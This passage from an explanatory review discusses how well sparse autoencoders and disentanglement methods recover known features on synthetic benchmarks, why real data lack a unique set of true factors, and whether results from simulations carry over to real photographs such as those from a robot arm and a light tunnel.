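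No design came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, and the best MCC, although their reconstructions were poor. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstructions but scored badly on both measures of recovery. Choosing between the two by explained variance would therefore have selected the one with worse recovery. Allowing more active codes raised recall and lowered precision.

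Supervised probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the true labels, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information in an easily readable form. Part of the gap between the probes and the SAEs may come from the scoring, because the probes' thresholds were tuned to maximize F1, while an SAE code counted as firing whenever it was above zero. SAEs also have to find the features without labels.

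The ranking held when the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the family trees changed. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for most designs while slightly lowering F1. However, when the strength of each feature varied a lot, the standard SAE had the best MCC, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why.

### Why more overlap can improve reconstruction

In a further test, the researchers reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping all 16,384 features, which made the features overlap more. Explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit, where it rose even as MCC and F1 fell. They attribute the rise to Matching Pursuit fitting the accidental overlaps between features.

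A rough calculation supports the idea that a flexible way of choosing codes can reconstruct activations well with the wrong dictionary. It starts with 4,096 random directions unrelated to the true features, and 25 of them are picked greedily to fit an activation. In 1,536 dimensions, these 25 can account for at most about 20 per cent of the activation's squared length. In 256 dimensions, they can account for up to about 70 per cent, because some of the random directions will happen to point the right way.

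Later results complicate the case against Matching Pursuit. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in October with a slightly different generator, in which a child's strength no longer depended on its parent's. The table gives their MCC scores, averaged over three seeds. The second row is an estimate for random directions.

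| | 1,536 dimensions | 768 | 384 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with closest other feature | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Matching Pursuit lost some recovery as overlap grew, but much less than the other three, and it was the best of the four at the highest overlap. Matryoshka SAEs performed best at 768 dimensions (the benchmark's standard setting) and at 1,024, but not at 1,536 or at 512 and below. So a ranking from one synthetic setting may not hold in another, even when only the overlap changes.

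Vafaii and colleagues also introduced a method, BeFOND, which scored about 0.81 at 768 dimensions and 0.80 at 384. It adjusts its codes over repeated rounds, in which codes that explain the same part of an activation suppress one another. It takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

### Absorption and hedging

Some of these failures follow from the SAE's objective. Suppose a network has two features, "animal" and "dog", with directions **a** and **d** at right angles. Both have strength 1 when active, and "dog" is active only when "animal" is. A cat then produces the activation **a**, and a dog produces **a** + **d**. Suppose also that three in ten animals are dogs.

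An SAE with two codes could learn **a** and **d**, so that both codes fire for a dog. It could also learn **a** for animals other than dogs and the combined direction **a** + **d** for dogs. This second solution reconstructs every input just as well, with only one active code per animal. If the decoder columns have length 1, the codes for a dog sum to √2 ≈ 1.41 instead of 2. The penalty on the sum of the codes is therefore lower, and so is the total loss. This is called feature absorption, because the dog code has absorbed part of the animal feature.

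The "animal" code now fires only on animals, so someone who reads only its strongest examples would find nothing wrong. But it misses every dog, so its precision is 100 per cent and its recall is 70 per cent, for an F1 of 0.82. The dog code has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true dog direction, and switching it off would also remove "animal" from the activation.

Feature hedging arises when the SAE has too few codes. If it has only one code for both features, the direction with the smallest squared error is proportional to **a** + 0.37**d**. Compared with the pure direction **a**, this cuts the average squared error per animal from 0.30 to 0.19. The code is mostly "animal", with some "dog" mixed in because the two features occur together. This is leakage, as defined earlier, and the training objective favors it. Any correlation between two features can cause hedging, even if they aren't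 parent and child.

A second code removes the cause of hedging in this example but makes absorption possible. The Matryoshka design counters absorption by making the first group of codes reconstruct the input by itself. If that group contains "animal" but not "dog", the animal code must activate on dogs too. But the first group is itself a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this kind of mixing as the problem that better methods should solve, not as an unfair consequence of giving the SAE too few codes. That is reasonable if real SAEs are always too narrow, but it means that a score below 1 on their benchmark combines the effects of overlap, family structure and insufficient width.

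### A test with enough codes

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs that had enough codes for every feature. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and gave each SAE 3,200 codes. On average, 20 features were active at a time, and they set the SAEs to use 20 codes. The features fired independently, with no hierarchy among them. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some code was above 0.8.

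In the first version, each feature fired on 1 input in 160. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK recovered 3), while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active codes, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But the number of active features in their data varies around 20 from input to input, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. TopK succeeded and BatchTopK did not, although only BatchTopK allows for that variation. Such a large gap between two similar designs suggests that the difference comes from how training proceeds, and that the other designs might do much better with a different training recipe.

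In the second version, firing rates ranged from about 1 input in 16 to 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones. The uneven firing rates help explain how reconstruction can be so much better than recovery. The most common 9 per cent of features produce about 59 per cent of all firings and the rarer half produce less than 1 per cent, so an SAE can miss the rarer half and still reconstruct its inputs almost as well.

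That can't explain the result in the first version, where all features were equally common. The small number of dimensions matters more there. By the same calculation as before, 20 greedy picks from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions can account for up to about 90 per cent of an activation's squared length, so an explained variance of 0.67 is possible without any true directions.

These results are a counterexample to the claim that good reconstruction proves recovery, whether or not the synthetic data resembles a language model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues also report that SAEs with partly random, frozen weights score nearly as well as trained ones on several metrics for real models. The 7 to 9 per cent figure applies to one generator and one training recipe, and is not an estimate of how many features an SAE finds in a real network.

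### Why the two studies give such different impressions

The two tests differ in almost every setting. The F1 of 0.88 in one suggests that sparse autoencoders need improvement, while the result of 3 features out of 3,200 in the other suggests that they don't work.

| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 21 | 32 |
| Codes per feature | 0.25 | 1 |
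| Cosine with closest other feature | about 0.15 | about 0.37 |
| Active features per input | 34 in 768 dimensions | 20 in 100 dimensions |
| Rarest feature | 1 input in 2,000 | 1 in 160, or about 1 in 316,000 |
| Relations between features | correlations and family trees | none |
| Measure of recovery | average cosine after one-to-one pairing; F1 | share of features with a code above 0.8 |

The difference in features per dimension is modest, and overlap depends much more on the number of dimensions. The overlap between random directions shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions and grows only slowly with the number of features.

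The number of features active at once also matters. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. To recover k active features out of N, a nonlinear method needs on the order of k ln(N/k) dimensions. This gives about 210 dimensions for SynthSAEBench, which has 768, and about 102 for the other test, which has only 100. The rule leaves out a constant factor, so we can't use it to tell whether either test is possible, but the second is much closer to the limit.

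About half of the features in the uneven version of the other test are rarer than any feature in SynthSAEBench.

The recovery scores also measure different things. If every code had a cosine of 0.75 with its feature, the average would be 0.75, but the share above 0.8 would be zero. SynthSAEBench averages over 4,096 pairs, so the 12,288 features without a code don't lower its score. If the score were instead the share of all features recovered above 0.8, even a perfect SAE with 4,096 codes would reach only 25 per cent. Shi and colleagues likewise warn against reading the percentages as a common recovery rate.

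Two studies using SynthSAEBench ranked SAE designs differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test plain TopK, ranked Matryoshka first. When Korznikov and colleagues later ran their four designs on the benchmark, TopK came first and Matryoshka last, with scores of 0.64 and 0.31 when 20 codes were active. These scores are the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest codes, and the paper doesn't restate how many codes the SAEs had. TopK reached 0.83 with 100 active codes. An SAE with 4,096 codes could not come close to that if the average covered all 16,384 features, so the rerun must have differed in either the number of codes or the averaging. The conflicting rankings are weak evidence about which design is better until someone repeats both tests under the same conditions.

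### Does failure in an easy case count against harder ones?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. SAEs are based on the assumption that features are fixed directions which a network adds together. The benchmark makes this true by construction, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model, where the assumption may be false. Failure on the benchmark also weakens a common defence of SAEs, that they perform poorly on language models only because real features aren't fixed directions.

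The argument works only if the method itself caused the failure. The supervised probes suggest that it did, since they could recover the features from the same activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used synthetic tests to separate the two jobs of an SAE, which are learning the directions and working out which are active. They used an algorithm that solves for the codes of each input separately. It recovered the codes almost perfectly at every scale tested when it was given the true directions, even for new combinations of features, but still fell short with the directions that an SAE had learned. This means that SAEs fail mainly at learning the directions, even though a solution exists.

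The argument also assumes that real networks are no easier than the test, which is less certain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their benchmark has about as much overlap as a billion features would cause in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2,304 dimensions per layer. They acknowledge that this is considerably more than trillions of features would cause in larger models. The features in the other test overlap far more, as much as more than 10⁷⁰ random directions would in 2,304 dimensions. But real feature directions are probably not random, and those for related concepts may lie much closer together than random directions would.

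The overlap test by Vafaii and colleagues shows that heavy overlap can't be the only reason for imperfect recovery. At 1,536 dimensions, where overlap is lowest, none of the four established designs in the table scored above 0.74, and BeFOND scored 0.81. Some of the shortfall came from codes that never fired, which made up about 6 per cent of the codes in the Matryoshka SAEs. The test is only a partial check, because all of these SAEs were too narrow. The benchmark therefore satisfies the assumption about directions but violates the assumption that there are enough codes.

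Korznikov and colleagues make a stronger version of the argument. They say that because three of four designs fail with independent features, a more realistic test would only be harder. Their own results contradict this. Uneven firing rates are more realistic than equal ones, and they raised recovery for the three failing designs from almost nothing to between 7 and 9 per cent, while lowering it for TopK. More realistic data can therefore be easier for one method and harder for another. The lower-bound argument is a good reason to distrust a particular SAE until it passes the test, but a weak basis for predicting how badly it will do on a real network.

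Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that nobody knows the right number of features for synthetic data, or the right correlations, family structure and overlap among them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reduces the guesswork by taking its "true" directions from an SAE trained on Gemma-3-270M, a small language model. But this assumes that the trained SAE found sensible directions. The set-up also keeps only directions with cosines below 0.2 and makes each feature fire independently on a fifth of inputs.

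Real activations can also have properties that nobody thought to include in synthetic data. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical SAEs on different networks. Almost no codes were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72 per cent were on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The main cause was a large constant offset in AlphaFold3's activations, which left many codes unable to fire from the start. The fixed offset in SynthSAEBench has a length of 0.5, compared with an average activation length of 28, so tests on the benchmark would not reveal this failure.

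## Why do real datasets have no single set of true factors?

Photographs and language-model activations don't come with a table of true factors, as synthetic benchmarks do. People often confuse three explanations for this. The factors may exist but be unrecorded. They may exist, but the data may fit other factors equally well. Or several descriptions may be equally good, with no single true one.

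The explanations have different remedies. Researchers can fix missing labels by measuring more. If the data fit several sets of factors, more data of the same kind won't help, and researchers need a new kind of data or extra assumptions. If no set of factors is more correct than the others, data can't settle the choice, and researchers have to choose a set that suits their purpose.

Of the three explanations, missing labels are the easiest to deal with. The camera that took a holiday photograph was at a definite height, which someone could have measured and recorded. A few physical experiments come with records of this kind, for example an optical experiment whose inputs the researchers set themselves.

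### Data that fit more than one answer

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a small example. A computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. Setting μ = 1 and σ = 1 gives heads 84 per cent of the time, and so does setting μ = 2 and σ = 2, so no number of tosses could show which pair the program used.

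The same thing can happen with factors. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

Now turn the axes by an angle θ:

c₁ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ

c₂ = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ.

When we square these and add them, the cross terms cancel and c₁² + c₂² = z₁² + z₂². A rotation also leaves areas unchanged, so the density needs no further correction:

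p(c₁, c₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(c₁² + c₂²)/2).

This is the density we started with, so c₁ and c₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. Suppose one program draws z₁ and z₂ and makes an image from them. A second program could draw c₁ and c₂ from the same bell curves, rotate them back, then follow the first program's steps. Both programs produce every image with the same probability. The true factors are z₁ and z₂ for the first program and c₁ and c₂ for the second, and at 45 degrees each c is an equal mixture of the two z's. No set of images, however large, can be evidence for one program over the other. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that variational autoencoders usually assume Gaussian factors, so they have this problem too.

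Because the disc's factors are uniform, not Gaussian, a plain rotation of them can be detected. The pairs (p, b) fill a square, which the rotation turns into a diamond. When c₁ is near its maximum of √2, c₂ has to be near zero, so the rotated codes depend on each other even though they are uncorrelated. Independent component analysis (ICA) can use such dependence to recover the factors, up to order, sign and scale, if the data are an invertible linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian factors.

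But pixels do not depend linearly on position. When the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is no longer enough to identify a single set of factors, because of a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For example, in a dataset of people's heights and weights, each person's weight can be replaced with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height, and the two numbers together still determine the weight. One could also start from weight and use percentiles of height, or start from the sum of the two. Each choice gives a different pair of independent numbers from which height and weight can be recovered.

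Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized this construction in 1999 and showed that nonlinear ICA has a vast number of solutions when the observations are independent draws. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it an absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as a true factor if independence were the only criterion.

Locatello and colleagues turned this into an impossibility theorem for disentanglement. It states that for two or more independent factors z whose distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, although each output of f depends on every input almost everywhere. One such function for the disc converts p and b to standard normal variables, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts each result back to a uniform distribution. It sends p = 0.4 and b = −0.2 to about 0.15 and −0.42. The new codes are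 independent and uniform between −1 and 1, like p and b, but each mixes position with brightness. An encoder that is disentangled with respect to one pair is entangled with respect to the other, and we cannot tell from the images which pair the program used.

The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. A method can still succeed, but only if its assumptions, which they call inductive biases, suit the data. The separate noise that a β-VAE adds to each code is one such assumption. A high score on Shapes3D is evidence that a method's assumptions suit Shapes3D, but other images may need different ones.

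### What restores identifiability

Extra information can rule out the false solutions. Suppose the two Gaussian factors describe scenes in two rooms. Both factors have variance 1 in the first room, while in the second z₁ has variance 4 and z₂ still has variance 1. Codes rotated by 45 degrees are independent in the first room but have a correlation of −0.6 in the second, so requiring independent codes in both rooms rules out the rotation. The room is an auxiliary variable, an observed label that varies with the factors' distribution.

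The same idea works for nonlinear mixing if there are enough different conditions. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that requires 2N + 1 conditions for N factors. That is 5 conditions for the disc's two factors, but 32,769 for 16,384 factors, the number of features in SynthSAEBench. Even with enough conditions, the method recovers only some function of each separate factor, which may not be the factor itself. In the simplest models that Hyvärinen and colleagues review, this function can be the square, so the recovered value for position could be the same on the left and the right.

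| Extra information | Why it helps | What it requires of real data |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variable | Codes must be independent in every condition | A label for each observation, and many conditions that change the factors in different ways but leave the mixing alone |
| Order in time | Codes must also be independent across time lags | Recordings in sequence, with factors that have a memory of their own but do not influence one another |
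| Interventions | The response to a change shows what a factor controls | Access to the system, and a way to change one factor without disturbing the rest |
| Several views | The views share a common source | Matched recordings of the same underlying state |
| Sparse influence | Each factor affects its own pattern of measurements | Factors that each affect only some measurements, in distinguishable patterns |

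Interventions can also serve as the conditions in the first row. They are hard to arrange for hidden factors, because an experimenter has to know that an action changed only one factor before knowing what the factors are. An archive of photographs offers no interventions. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2019) studies how to recover hidden factors from several views. Two cameras filming one scene could supply these views, but most image collections have only one photograph of each moment.

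With sparse influence, one measurement might depend on factors 1 and 2 and another on factors 1 and 3, so that factor 1 is the only one they share. Photographs often violate this. Lighting and camera angle can both change every pixel, in which case no group of pixels depends on one without the other. Sparse autoencoders rely on a different kind of sparsity, in which few features are active at once but each can affect every neuron in the layer.

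Researchers can also restrict the mixing function, which maps factors to data, but it is easy to restrict it too much. If every small step in the factors had to produce a step of the same length in the data, and different factors had to move the data at right angles, the mixing function could only be a rotation, a reflection, a shift or a combination of these. Such a function could not describe how a camera turns a scene into an image.

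### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Real data will rarely meet such conditions exactly. In September 2026, Li and colleagues studied what happens when one of them fails. Earlier theorems assumed that each observation could be divided into three blocks that were independent once the factors were known. If the factor is the state of a patient's lung cancer, a chest X-ray can break this assumption, because how deeply the patient breathed in still affects many parts of the image at once.

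Li and colleagues describe two regimes. If the violation is below a threshold, they state that recovery remains exact. Otherwise, they give an upper bound on the error:

ε ≤ (κP + κ̂P̂) / c.

The error ε is the distance between the recovered factors and the nearest allowed transformation of the true ones. P is an upper limit on the size of the violation, and it is zero when the blocks are independent given the factors. The amplification κ is at least 1, and it is large when some differences in the factors barely affect the first block. P̂ and κ̂ are the corresponding quantities for the learned model. The sensitivity c is the smallest change in the distribution of the second block when the factors change by one unit.

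As a hypothetical example, if both amplifications are 2, both violations are 0.01 and c is 0.5, the error is at most 0.08. Doubling the violations doubles this bound to 0.16. With the original violations but a c ten times smaller, the bound would be 0.8.

Here, any smooth, invertible function of all the factors together is an allowed transformation, so even the rotated disc has an error of zero. The bound applies to the whole set of factors (the subspace) and does not limit leakage between single codes. Li and colleagues leave an approximate result for single codes to future work.

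The paper's claim of exact recovery below the threshold calls for caution. In its synthetic data, all three blocks share a disturbance, and two of the blocks depend on the factors only through the sum of factor and disturbance. If we treat this sum as the factor, the three blocks are exactly independent given the sum, because every quantity is Gaussian before a final nonlinear step. The data then fit a model with no violation, yet the sum is not a function of the true factors alone. With a disturbance one tenth as strong as the factors, the correlation between the sum and the factors would be 0.995, so the error is small but not zero. Either this example does not meet the theorem's conditions or the proof has a flaw. The threshold is a likely source of the problem, because it requires gaps between certain values that the factors determine, and for continuous factors there are usually no such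 gaps.

The bound is also hard to evaluate on real data, because P, κ and c all depend on how the observations are distributed given the true factors, which are unknown. Using the learned factors instead would assume what the researcher wants to check. With continuous factors and smooth noise, κ can be infinite, and then the bound gives no limit.

The experiments do not fill this gap. On synthetic data, the method's MCC was 0.80 with 8 factors and 0.61 with 18, compared with 0.64 and 0.47 for a model that assumed independent blocks. On photographs of 4,101 people, the method identified the person correctly 96.2 per cent of the time, compared with 93.1 per cent for that model, but this accuracy doesn't measure whether any code follows a single factor.

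### Four readings, two degrees of freedom

Even complete measurements can leave the list of factors open. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a current flowing through a resistor. Instruments can measure the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V, but two laws connect these quantities:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR.

R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α measures how strongly resistance rises with temperature. Suppose R₀ is 100 ohms at 20 °C and α is 0.004 per degree. At 45 °C the resistance is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.2 amperes then gives 22 volts. Temperature and current determine resistance and voltage, so the two laws leave the four quantities with only two degrees of freedom.

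As long as current is flowing, any two of the four readings determine the other two, except temperature and resistance, which leave the current unknown. So there are five complete lists of two factors, as well as the full list of four. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone.

A disentanglement score depends on which factors are treated as the true ones. Suppose an encoder outputs resistance and voltage. It is perfectly disentangled when scored against those two factors. But if it is scored against temperature and current, the same encoder's voltage code counts as entangled because it depends on both.

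A causal criterion can single out one pair of factors, but which pair depends on how the circuit is wired. Temperature and current are the natural pair if the room sets the temperature and a power supply sets the current, but a battery that holds the voltage fixed would make it temperature and voltage. An engineer worried about overheating might prefer the power, IV, which is not among the four readings.

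Labels in photo datasets involve similar choices. An annotator might label the same object "vehicle", "car" or "red hatchback", and might record the weather or leave it out. Even equally complete descriptions can use different factors. The teapot images of Eastwood and Williams used amounts of red, green and blue to set colour, whereas a painter might use hue, saturation and brightness. Each set of three numbers can be converted into the other, but brightening a colour changes all three of the red, green and blue amounts and only one of the painter's numbers. For the teapots, we can at least check which numbers the program drew. The labels for a street photograph are whatever the annotators were asked to record, so a method that misses them may have found another good description.

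### The units of a language model

Defining a feature as a single direction is a choice. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) cites a finding that the weekdays form a cycle in GPT-2's activations. A circle needs two dimensions, and any two perpendicular axes in its plane describe it equally well. Runs with different seeds might settle on different axes, so it may be better to treat the whole plane as one unit.

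Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members do not break down into smaller parts. They call these canonical units. Earlier work had conjectured that a large enough dictionary would contain the "true features". It had also found that codes split as dictionaries grow. For example, a single code for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three in a larger SAE.

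The team compared eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 codes. They used a technique called stitching, which adds a code from a larger SAE to a smaller one. The code carries something the smaller SAE missed if the reconstruction improves, and duplicates something it already represents if the reconstruction gets worse. Because testing every combination would take too long, they classed a code as new if its cosine similarity to the closest code in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 codes in the second-smallest SAE were new. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure" and had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to its closest counterpart in the smallest SAE.

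Other codes were similar to codes in the smaller SAE, sometimes to several at once, which suggests that codes merge as well as split. The team illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six codes, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and then needs only one active code per object instead of two. This lowers the sparsity penalty, just as the combined dog code did.

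Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 codes and used about four of them for each direction. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, astronomy and German. A language model given descriptions of a direction's parts picked the matching direction out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

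These results are good evidence that an SAE's units depend on its dictionary size, at least in the two language models the team studied, but weaker evidence that the network has no units of its own. A small dictionary can be incomplete just because it is small. The merging may come from the sparsity penalty, which is part of the SAE, not the network. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance of the directions, so the Einstein direction may contain something specific to Einstein that the parts leave out. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

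### Could the network's own computation settle it?

A network's features are arguably less arbitrary than the factors of a photograph. Nothing in a photograph depends on how someone describes it, but the later layers of a network compute with its activations. How they use the activations could favor one set of features over others that fit the distribution of the activations equally well.

Suppose a layer stores the two Gaussian factors, z₁ and z₂, and a later neuron computes ReLU(z₁ − 1). This neuron depends only on z₁, but if we describe the layer using codes rotated by 45 degrees, it depends on both codes. The two descriptions give identical outputs, though the rotated one is more complicated. If every later step used z₁ or z₂ separately, we would have good reason to call these the network's features. But if some steps used z₁ and others used z₁ + z₂, no single rotation of the codes would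 give the simplest description of every step.

Testing this requires intervening on the network, which is much easier than intervening on the world. Researchers could change one code at a time, predict the effect on later layers, and check the predictions on new inputs. They would have to do this for several rival dictionaries, including smaller, larger and rotated ones, and compare accounts of similar length. For the Einstein code, they could check whether later layers respond to the whole direction as they would to the sum of its parts. Leask and colleagues based their comparisons mainly on directions and reconstruction error, which do not show how later layers respond.

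Leask and colleagues cite a cleaner example, a network that learned to predict moves in Othello and represents the state of the board. A researcher could describe each square as black, white or empty, or as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other. If one description gave simpler rules for predicting the network's moves after edits, across many positions, that would be good evidence that the network uses that description. If both worked equally well, or if the better one changed from task to task, the researcher would still have to choose between them, as with the resistor.

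## Does success on synthetic data carry over to real data?

The cleanest way to test whether success carries over is to use the same known factors and change only how the images are made. This requires a physical apparatus whose settings researchers control and a simulation of it. Researchers have built only a few such pairs.

### A robot arm, filmed and rendered

*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2019) introduced MPI3D, an early dataset of real photographs with known factors. A robot arm held a 3D-printed object inside a cage lined with black sheets, while cameras at three heights photographed it. The dataset has seven factors: 6 object colours, 6 shapes, 2 sizes, 3 camera heights, 3 background colours and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints. It contains a photograph of every combination, 1,036,800 in total.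 The team also rendered every combination twice, once so realistically that the images are hard to tell from photographs and once in a simplified "toy" style.

They trained 270 models, using six kinds of VAE with five settings and three seeds on each of the three datasets. Models trained on renderings scored poorly on the photographs, but the renderings did help with choosing a method and its settings. When retrained on photographs, the configuration that had done best on the realistic renderings beat a randomly chosen one 72 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the configuration that had done best on the toy renderings. Chance would be 50 per cent. With only 30 configurations and three seeds, the toy renderings' small lead may be luck.

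MPI3D is easier than most real data because its factors are independent, its lighting is even, and the sheets block out the surroundings. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) introduced a harder dataset, in which a robot finger and a cube share a small stage. The finger can't pass through the cube or the floor, so some combinations of factor values are impossible and the factors are partly dependent. The dataset has a million simulated images and 1,809 labelled photographs.

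No model captured all seven factors with the small networks that earlier studies had used. A much larger network could, but high disentanglement also required weak supervision from pairs of images that differ in exactly one factor. Of the models trained on such pairs, 29 per cent had a DCI-D above 0.99. Methods that work on dSprites may therefore need both bigger networks and extra information to work on more detailed scenes, even simulated ones.

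### The light tunnel

These studies used VAEs. Causal representation learning is a newer family of methods that allow the true factors to influence one another and often try to recover the graph of those influences. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three such methods on a light tunnel, a long chamber with a coloured light source, two rotating polarizing filters and a camera. The true factors are the five inputs the researchers control: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the filter angles θ₁ and θ₂. The amount of light that gets through both filters varies roughly with cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), and reflections off the filter frames reveal the separate angles.

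The simulated copy takes the same five inputs. A small neural network, trained on separate data from the tunnel, draws the images, and physical formulas supply the sensor readings. The same inputs always produce the same output, unlike in the real tunnel, where the light source flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera and sensors add noise. The relative strength of the noise in the images depends on the filter angles.

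The contrastive method learns by comparing conditions in which an experimenter has shifted one factor at a time. Gamella and colleagues gave it 10,000 images without a shift and 10,000 for each of five shifts. They drew the inputs from a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, as the method's theory requires. They gave CITRIS, a method for time series, a sequence of 100,000 steps and a record of which factor, if any, the experimenter had changed at each step. The table gives averages over five seeds.

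| Method and measure | Simulated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC (higher is better) | 0.891 | 0.285 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph (lower is better) | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS: R² for each factor from its own codes (higher is better) | 0.120 | 0.092 |
| CITRIS: highest R² from another factor's codes (lower is better) | 0.636 | 0.620 |

The graph error counts missing and false arrows. Because the researchers gave the recovered graph as many arrows as the true one, every missing arrow comes with a false one. An error of 2.0 therefore means one misplaced arrow, and 7.6 means almost four. The five runs on real images also produced very different graphs.

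An MCC of 0.285 is higher than noise would produce, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 8 per cent of a factor's variance. The MCC of 0.891 on simulated images may somewhat overstate how well the factors were separated, because the factors were correlated and Joshi and colleagues showed that correlation can raise the MCC of mixed codes. But the factors had the same distribution in both datasets, so their correlation doesn't explain the drop.

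The multiview method combines several kinds of measurement and keeps the factors they share. It recovered the three colours from the images and readings of electric current and light intensity, even though different colours can give similar readings, which violates an assumption of the method's theory. It failed to recover either filter angle from the images and an angle sensor, although the sensor's readings give the angle almost directly. The sensor's encoder had learned the angle, but the image encoder had not. Results on the simulated data were not noticeably better.

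CITRIS failed on both kinds of data. The high values in the table's last row mean that codes assigned to one factor carried a lot of information about another. Correlated factors can't explain these values, because Gamella and colleagues scored CITRIS on a separate set with independent factors.

### Noise, training or a faulty test?

Gamella and colleagues conclude that the contrastive method is highly sensitive to noise in the process that turns factors into images. They suggest that noise makes the experimenter's shifts hard to detect. This is plausible, but a small network generated the simulated images, so they may differ from the photographs in other ways too. One could test the explanation by adding realistic noise to the simulated images, or by averaging repeated photographs taken at the same settings.

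Noise can't be the main problem for the other two methods, which also did badly on noise-free images. The theory behind CITRIS also allows for noise. For the multiview method, the problem probably lies in training. When the researchers trained the same image encoder on labelled examples, it recovered the two angles with an R² of 0.993. So the images contained the information and the network could extract it, but it did not learn to do so without labels.

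A method may fail a simple test for incidental reasons, such as a bug, unsuitable preprocessing or badly chosen settings. In early trials by Gamella and colleagues, the contrastive method failed whenever the noise terms in the causal model did not average zero. To guard against such failures, they reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers, got help from the developers of two of the methods and searched widely over settings. They left out the usual way of selecting CITRIS models because it needs the true factors, though scores during training gave no sign that this mattered.

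The contrastive method did fairly well on images from the simulated copy with the same code and the same kind of network, so a basic bug is unlikely, though settings that suit clean images may still be wrong for noisy ones. For the multiview method and CITRIS, the simulated results don't show whether the problem lies in the method or in how it was trained, and Gamella and colleagues say they can't rule out poor architecture choices or too little data.

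*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* now makes weaker claims than it first did. The original abstract described the tunnel as a system where the methods "are expected to work" and reported that all of them failed to recover the factors. The corrected version says that the tunnel satisfies the "basic problem setup" and that the methods fail to recover the factors consistently. The corrections followed discussions with Francesco Locatello and others, and one correction concerned the R² scores for the multiview method.

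Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), who include Locatello, cite the study in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* but warn about R². They trained an encoder to capture only the first of three causally related factors. Its R² was 0.998 for that factor, but also 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two, because the first factor helps to predict them. A high R² therefore doesn't prove that an encoder has captured a factor. This doesn't explain the multiview method's low scores for the angles, because correlated factors tend to raise R².

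The tunnel's images are real, but its causal structure is artificial because the researchers chose how the inputs influence one another. The results help evaluate assumptions about how factors become images, but they don't show whether factors in nature affect one another linearly or whether real interventions change only one factor at a time.

### Moving a trained representation to photographs

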